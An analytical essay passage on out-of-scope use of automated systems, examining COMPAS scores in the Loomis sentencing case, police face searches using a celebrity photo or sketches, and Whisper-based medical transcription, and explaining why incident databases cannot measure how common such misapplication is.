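Good performance can also encourage misuse. NHTSA found that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it because it was easy to switch on and took so much control of the car. Users have little reason to keep checking a system that rarely makes mistakes, so an ideal system might lead more people to use it carelessly than a mediocre one would.

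Tan and colleagues' wording allows honest marketing and clear instructions to count as prevention, but their examples are barriers in the car itself, and an engineer working from those examples is unlikely to check the marketing. The taxonomy would be better if it listed the likelihood that people will attempt unintended use as a fourth factor, to be assessed by examining things such as the product's name, its instructions and how capable it appears.

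Manufacturers currently lack the data to estimate it. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data only on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that police reported in 2021. Crash data would miss most misuse anyway, such as when a driver looks at a phone for ten minutes and gets home safely. A manufacturer would need to sample ordinary trips, which would raise the same privacy problem that Microsoft had with its customers.

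## Three cases of out-of-scope use, and how common such cases are

Critics have objected to the use of a recidivism score, a police face search and a speech transcriber outside their proper scope. The three cases fit the definition of misapplication to very different degrees, mainly because the harm in some of them depends on the system making mistakes.

### A recidivism score at sentencing

COMPAS is a tool that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment, according to the court opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so outsiders can't confirm that COMPAS uses machine learning, but a simple statistical score would raise the same problem.

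Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The report prepared for the judge included these scores, with a warning that they were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecution still presented the scores as factors in choosing a sentence. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation.

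A judge could not work out how much punishment someone deserves from even a perfect forecast of reoffending. The opinion lists four main purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping offenders away from the public. A forecast is useful for segregation and perhaps for rehabilitation, but retribution depends on what the person has already done. If a judge adds two years because of a high score, the offender may serve more time than the crime deserves even though the score was right. The court said that using such a tool to set the length and severity of a sentence was "a poor fit". This is misapplication in the strict sense, because the harm does not depend on any error in the score.

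COMPAS also identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections gives the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it when they do. If a score turns out to be misleading, a prison sentence is much harder to revise than a treatment plan.

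In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as one factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. These uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe will often choose prison.

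The use was easy to detect because the judge announced it in court. Prevention was weak because it consisted of a warning that the judge could disregard. The court responded by requiring more warnings. Reports to judges must now state, for example, that Northpointe has kept its method secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk. These warnings may help a judge decide how much weight to give a score, but a warning had already failed to keep the scores out of the decision on probation.

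The company did not want to stop the practice either. In its announcement *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, which sells Northpointe's software, said that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Since equivant was now promoting the uses the court allowed, those uses look more like an application risk for the company, although using the score to set the length of a sentence would still be a misapplication.

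The second-order risk that the court discussed was discrimination. It cited an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have their risk rated too high. Northpointe disputes that analysis. Even perfectly accurate scores would leave the harm of undeserved punishment, which Tan and colleagues would have to put under other ethical risks. It is also unclear whether Loomis suffered this harm, because the judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The use fits the definition well, but the case does not prove that the use did any harm.

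### Celebrity lookalikes in police searches

The AI Incident Database's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) describes the search behind the celebrity example in the 2022 paper. In April 2017, a camera in a New York drugstore recorded a man reportedly stealing beer. The image was blurred, and the police department's face recognition system found no useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the detectives searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. They chose a candidate from the results, and officers arrested him.

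Some makers of such systems encouraged the police to search with drawings. Cognitec promoted its software for identifying people in sketches, and Vigilant Solutions marketed tools for turning an artist's drawing into a searchable image. For these companies, a search with a composite image was an intended use, so its risk was an application risk. Searching with a photo of a different person is harder to defend as an intended use, because the photo's only connection to the suspect is a detective's impression that the two look alike.

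Face recognition software worked badly on sketches, even where companies advertised that use. In 2013 researchers ran sketches through a Cognitec algorithm that returned 200 candidates from a database of 10,000 faces. The list included the right person between 4.1% and 6.7% of the time. A random list of 200 would include that person 2% of the time, so the software did only two to three times as well as chance.

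Even a perfect ranking of faces by similarity can point to an innocent lookalike, so human review is important. Review offers some protection when the search used a celebrity's photo, because detectives can compare each candidate with the original footage. When the search used a sketch based on a witness's description, they have only the sketch to compare with. If the artist drew the jaw wrong, a careful reviewer will favor candidates who match that error.

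The missing safeguard was a limit on the images officers could submit. A maker could have programmed the software to reject drawings, and a police force could have banned substitute photos. New York's police did have a rule that a possible match was not enough for an arrest, but they did not specify what further evidence officers needed. In one case, an officer texted a witness a single photo, asked whether this was the man, and made an arrest after the witness said yes. Even if the search itself was proper, this was also a misapplication, because the officer treated an investigative lead as close to an identification.

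This second kind of misuse has been the more persistent problem. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after face recognition matches, often without doing basic checks. Under a June 2024 legal settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result. A rule like this directly limits how police use the software, and it works even if the software makes mistakes.

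Substitute photos and unequal accuracy can combine to produce the discrimination that Tan and colleagues warn of. Suppose that searches with proper photos lead police to an innocent person in 1% of cases for one group and 2% for another. If substitute photos make such errors five times as common for both groups, the rates rise to 5% and 10%, and the gap grows from one percentage point to five. Detectives can therefore widen a disparity even if they treat both groups the same way. Banning substitute photos would bring the gap back to one point, but removing it would require better accuracy for the second group.

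Equal accuracy would not make the searches harmless. In discussing application risk, Tan and colleagues point out that accuracy figures for whole groups do not measure how badly a mistake affects an individual, such as an innocent person the police arrest.

### Whisper in medical visits

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that anyone can download. OpenAI recommended in the model's documentation against using it in high-risk domains such as decision-making, where inaccuracies can have serious consequences. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool, built by the company Nabla, to transcribe medical visits.

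Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found that about 1% of the Whisper transcriptions they tested contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The rate was higher for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for instance because the passages described violence. They tested a 2023 version on recordings that were not medical consultations, and in March 2025 OpenAI released newer transcription models, for which it reported fewer errors. The 1% figure therefore shows why the warning mattered, but it is not an estimate of how often the tools doctors use today invent text.

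A perfect transcriber would record what the doctor and patient said without harming the patient. Under the strict definition, this case is therefore mainly a robustness risk, even though the maker had warned against the use.

Comparing Whisper to the essay scorer doesn't quite make Whisper a case of misapplication. The scorer can be ideal for homework without being accurate enough for exams, because a homework score that is a point out is still good enough. A caption with an invented sentence is a bad caption, so Whisper has the same defect when captioning videos as when transcribing for medical records, though the defect is more harmful in medicine.

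The case still belongs in a discussion of misapplication because the sensible response is the same as for any other unsuitable use, which is to keep the system out of a setting for which it isn't good enough. Anyone could download the model, so OpenAI had little more than its written recommendation to rely on. Nabla was better placed to catch errors, but its tool deleted the original audio, the Associated Press reported, which left doctors only their memory to check a transcript against. The resulting second-order risk is safety, since a doctor might act on an invented symptom or drug. It could also include discrimination if patients with speech disorders received worse records.

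### Why nobody can say how common misapplication is

The best source for a count is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compiles 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, drawn from three public databases. Two language models coded the incidents under written instructions. The study mainly compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, but its codebook also has a field for whether the harm arose from the use the provider intended.

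The coder states the system's intended purpose in a clause and then chooses "within purpose", "misuse" or "unclear". Harm from errors, bias or poor design counts as within purpose if people were using the system for its evident purpose. Misuse is any use outside that purpose. For misuse, the coder also records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Allmendinger and colleagues do not require a system to be ideal for its use to count as misuse, so a system can be both faulty and misused.

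Under these rules, a coder would probably classify the Harrelson search as misuse by the deployer. COMPAS is harder to classify, because Northpointe designed it for corrections and its seller later welcomed its use in sentencing. The use of Whisper would probably count as within purpose, because the codebook treats the company that puts a system on the market under its own name as the provider. Here that is Nabla, whose tool is for medical visits. OpenAI would be an "upstream provider", a component supplier whose intentions the coder does not consider. A count based on this field would therefore miss cases in which a company builds a product on another company's model against the model maker's advice.

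Allmendinger and colleagues do not report totals for the misuse field. They say the dataset they released records it for each incident, so other researchers should be able to count the codes. The codes' reliability would need checking first, because the paper gives figures for how well the two models agreed on the type of risk, the party harmed, where the harm arose and the companies involved, but not on misuse.

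The figure readers are most likely to quote instead, 43%, is not an estimate of misapplication. It is the share of incidents (3,828) that fall under "malicious actors and misuse", one of the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository. The codebook limits this domain to people who deliberately use AI to do harm. As an estimate of misapplication, the figure would be too high for one reason and too low for another.

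- It includes harmful uses that the creators intended. Someone who makes a fake nude with an app built for that purpose is using the app as designed, so Tan and colleagues would call this an application risk.
- It leaves out careless misuse. A driver who trusts a partly automated car too much would normally come under "overreliance and unsafe use", which is in a different domain.

Coders also choose only one type of risk per incident. If police misuse a face recognition system that is less accurate for some groups, the coder has to pick one label, and the count leaves out the other risk. The true share of misapplications could therefore be higher or lower than 43%.

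The 43% also depends heavily on which incidents are in the sample. When Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to companies' filings, the share fell to 8%. One reason is that 1,706 of the malicious cases have no company or other organisation recorded as being behind the AI system, as often happens when an anonymous fraudster is responsible.

A language model classified the reported incidents summarized in MIT's *incident overview*, and about half are tagged "intentionally caused". This share does not measure misapplication either. A government that buys a surveillance system and spies on its critics causes harm intentionally, but it uses the product as its maker intended. A driver who falls asleep behind the wheel is misusing the car, even though any harm that results is unintentional.

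Even perfect labels would not show how common out-of-scope use is, because most of the records come from the press. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and concluded that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. MIT's *incident view*, which draws on the same database, includes a similar caution about voluntary reporting. In their filings, companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in the sample.

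The bias probably distorts the record of misapplication in particular. According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. A driver in the back seat of a moving car makes a better news story than a judge who gives slightly too much weight to a score in hundreds of hearings.

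Mengesha and colleagues also explain why the number of reported incidents can rise without a system becoming more dangerous. The count depends on how much people use the system, how often a use leads to harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. In a simple model, it is the product of the three. If use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm, the count quadruples even though each use is as safe as before.

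The number of harms behind each incident report also varies widely. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the two entries represented two harms and the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Some entries concern one person, while others rest on statements about a company's whole user base.

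Mengesha and colleagues propose asking a narrower question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm separately. They do not apply the method to misapplication, but it would suit the cases in this section.

| System | A question that someone could answer | Where the evidence might be |
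|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | In how many Wisconsin sentencing hearings a year does a judge who has a COMPAS score use it to justify a longer sentence? | A random sample of hearing transcripts |
| Face recognition | How many of a police force's searches in a year use a drawing or a photo of someone else? | The force's search records and the submitted images |
| Medical transcription | How many visits a year do clinics transcribe with a model whose maker advises against that use? | Purchasing records and the suppliers' documentation |

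Answering these questions would have the advantage of counting uses as well as harms. A sample of transcripts, for example, would include hearings in which judges followed the rules. But this would require access to the records, and police forces have not always kept the necessary ones. New York's police made 2,878 arrests following face recognition searches in the system's first five and a half years, but the published figures do not show how many of those searches used an altered or substituted image.

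No such set of records exists for misapplication as a whole. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or when experts cannot agree on one. Misapplication probably meets that condition, since it ranges from a driver's inattention to a court's reading of a score, and nobody knows how often most of these happen.
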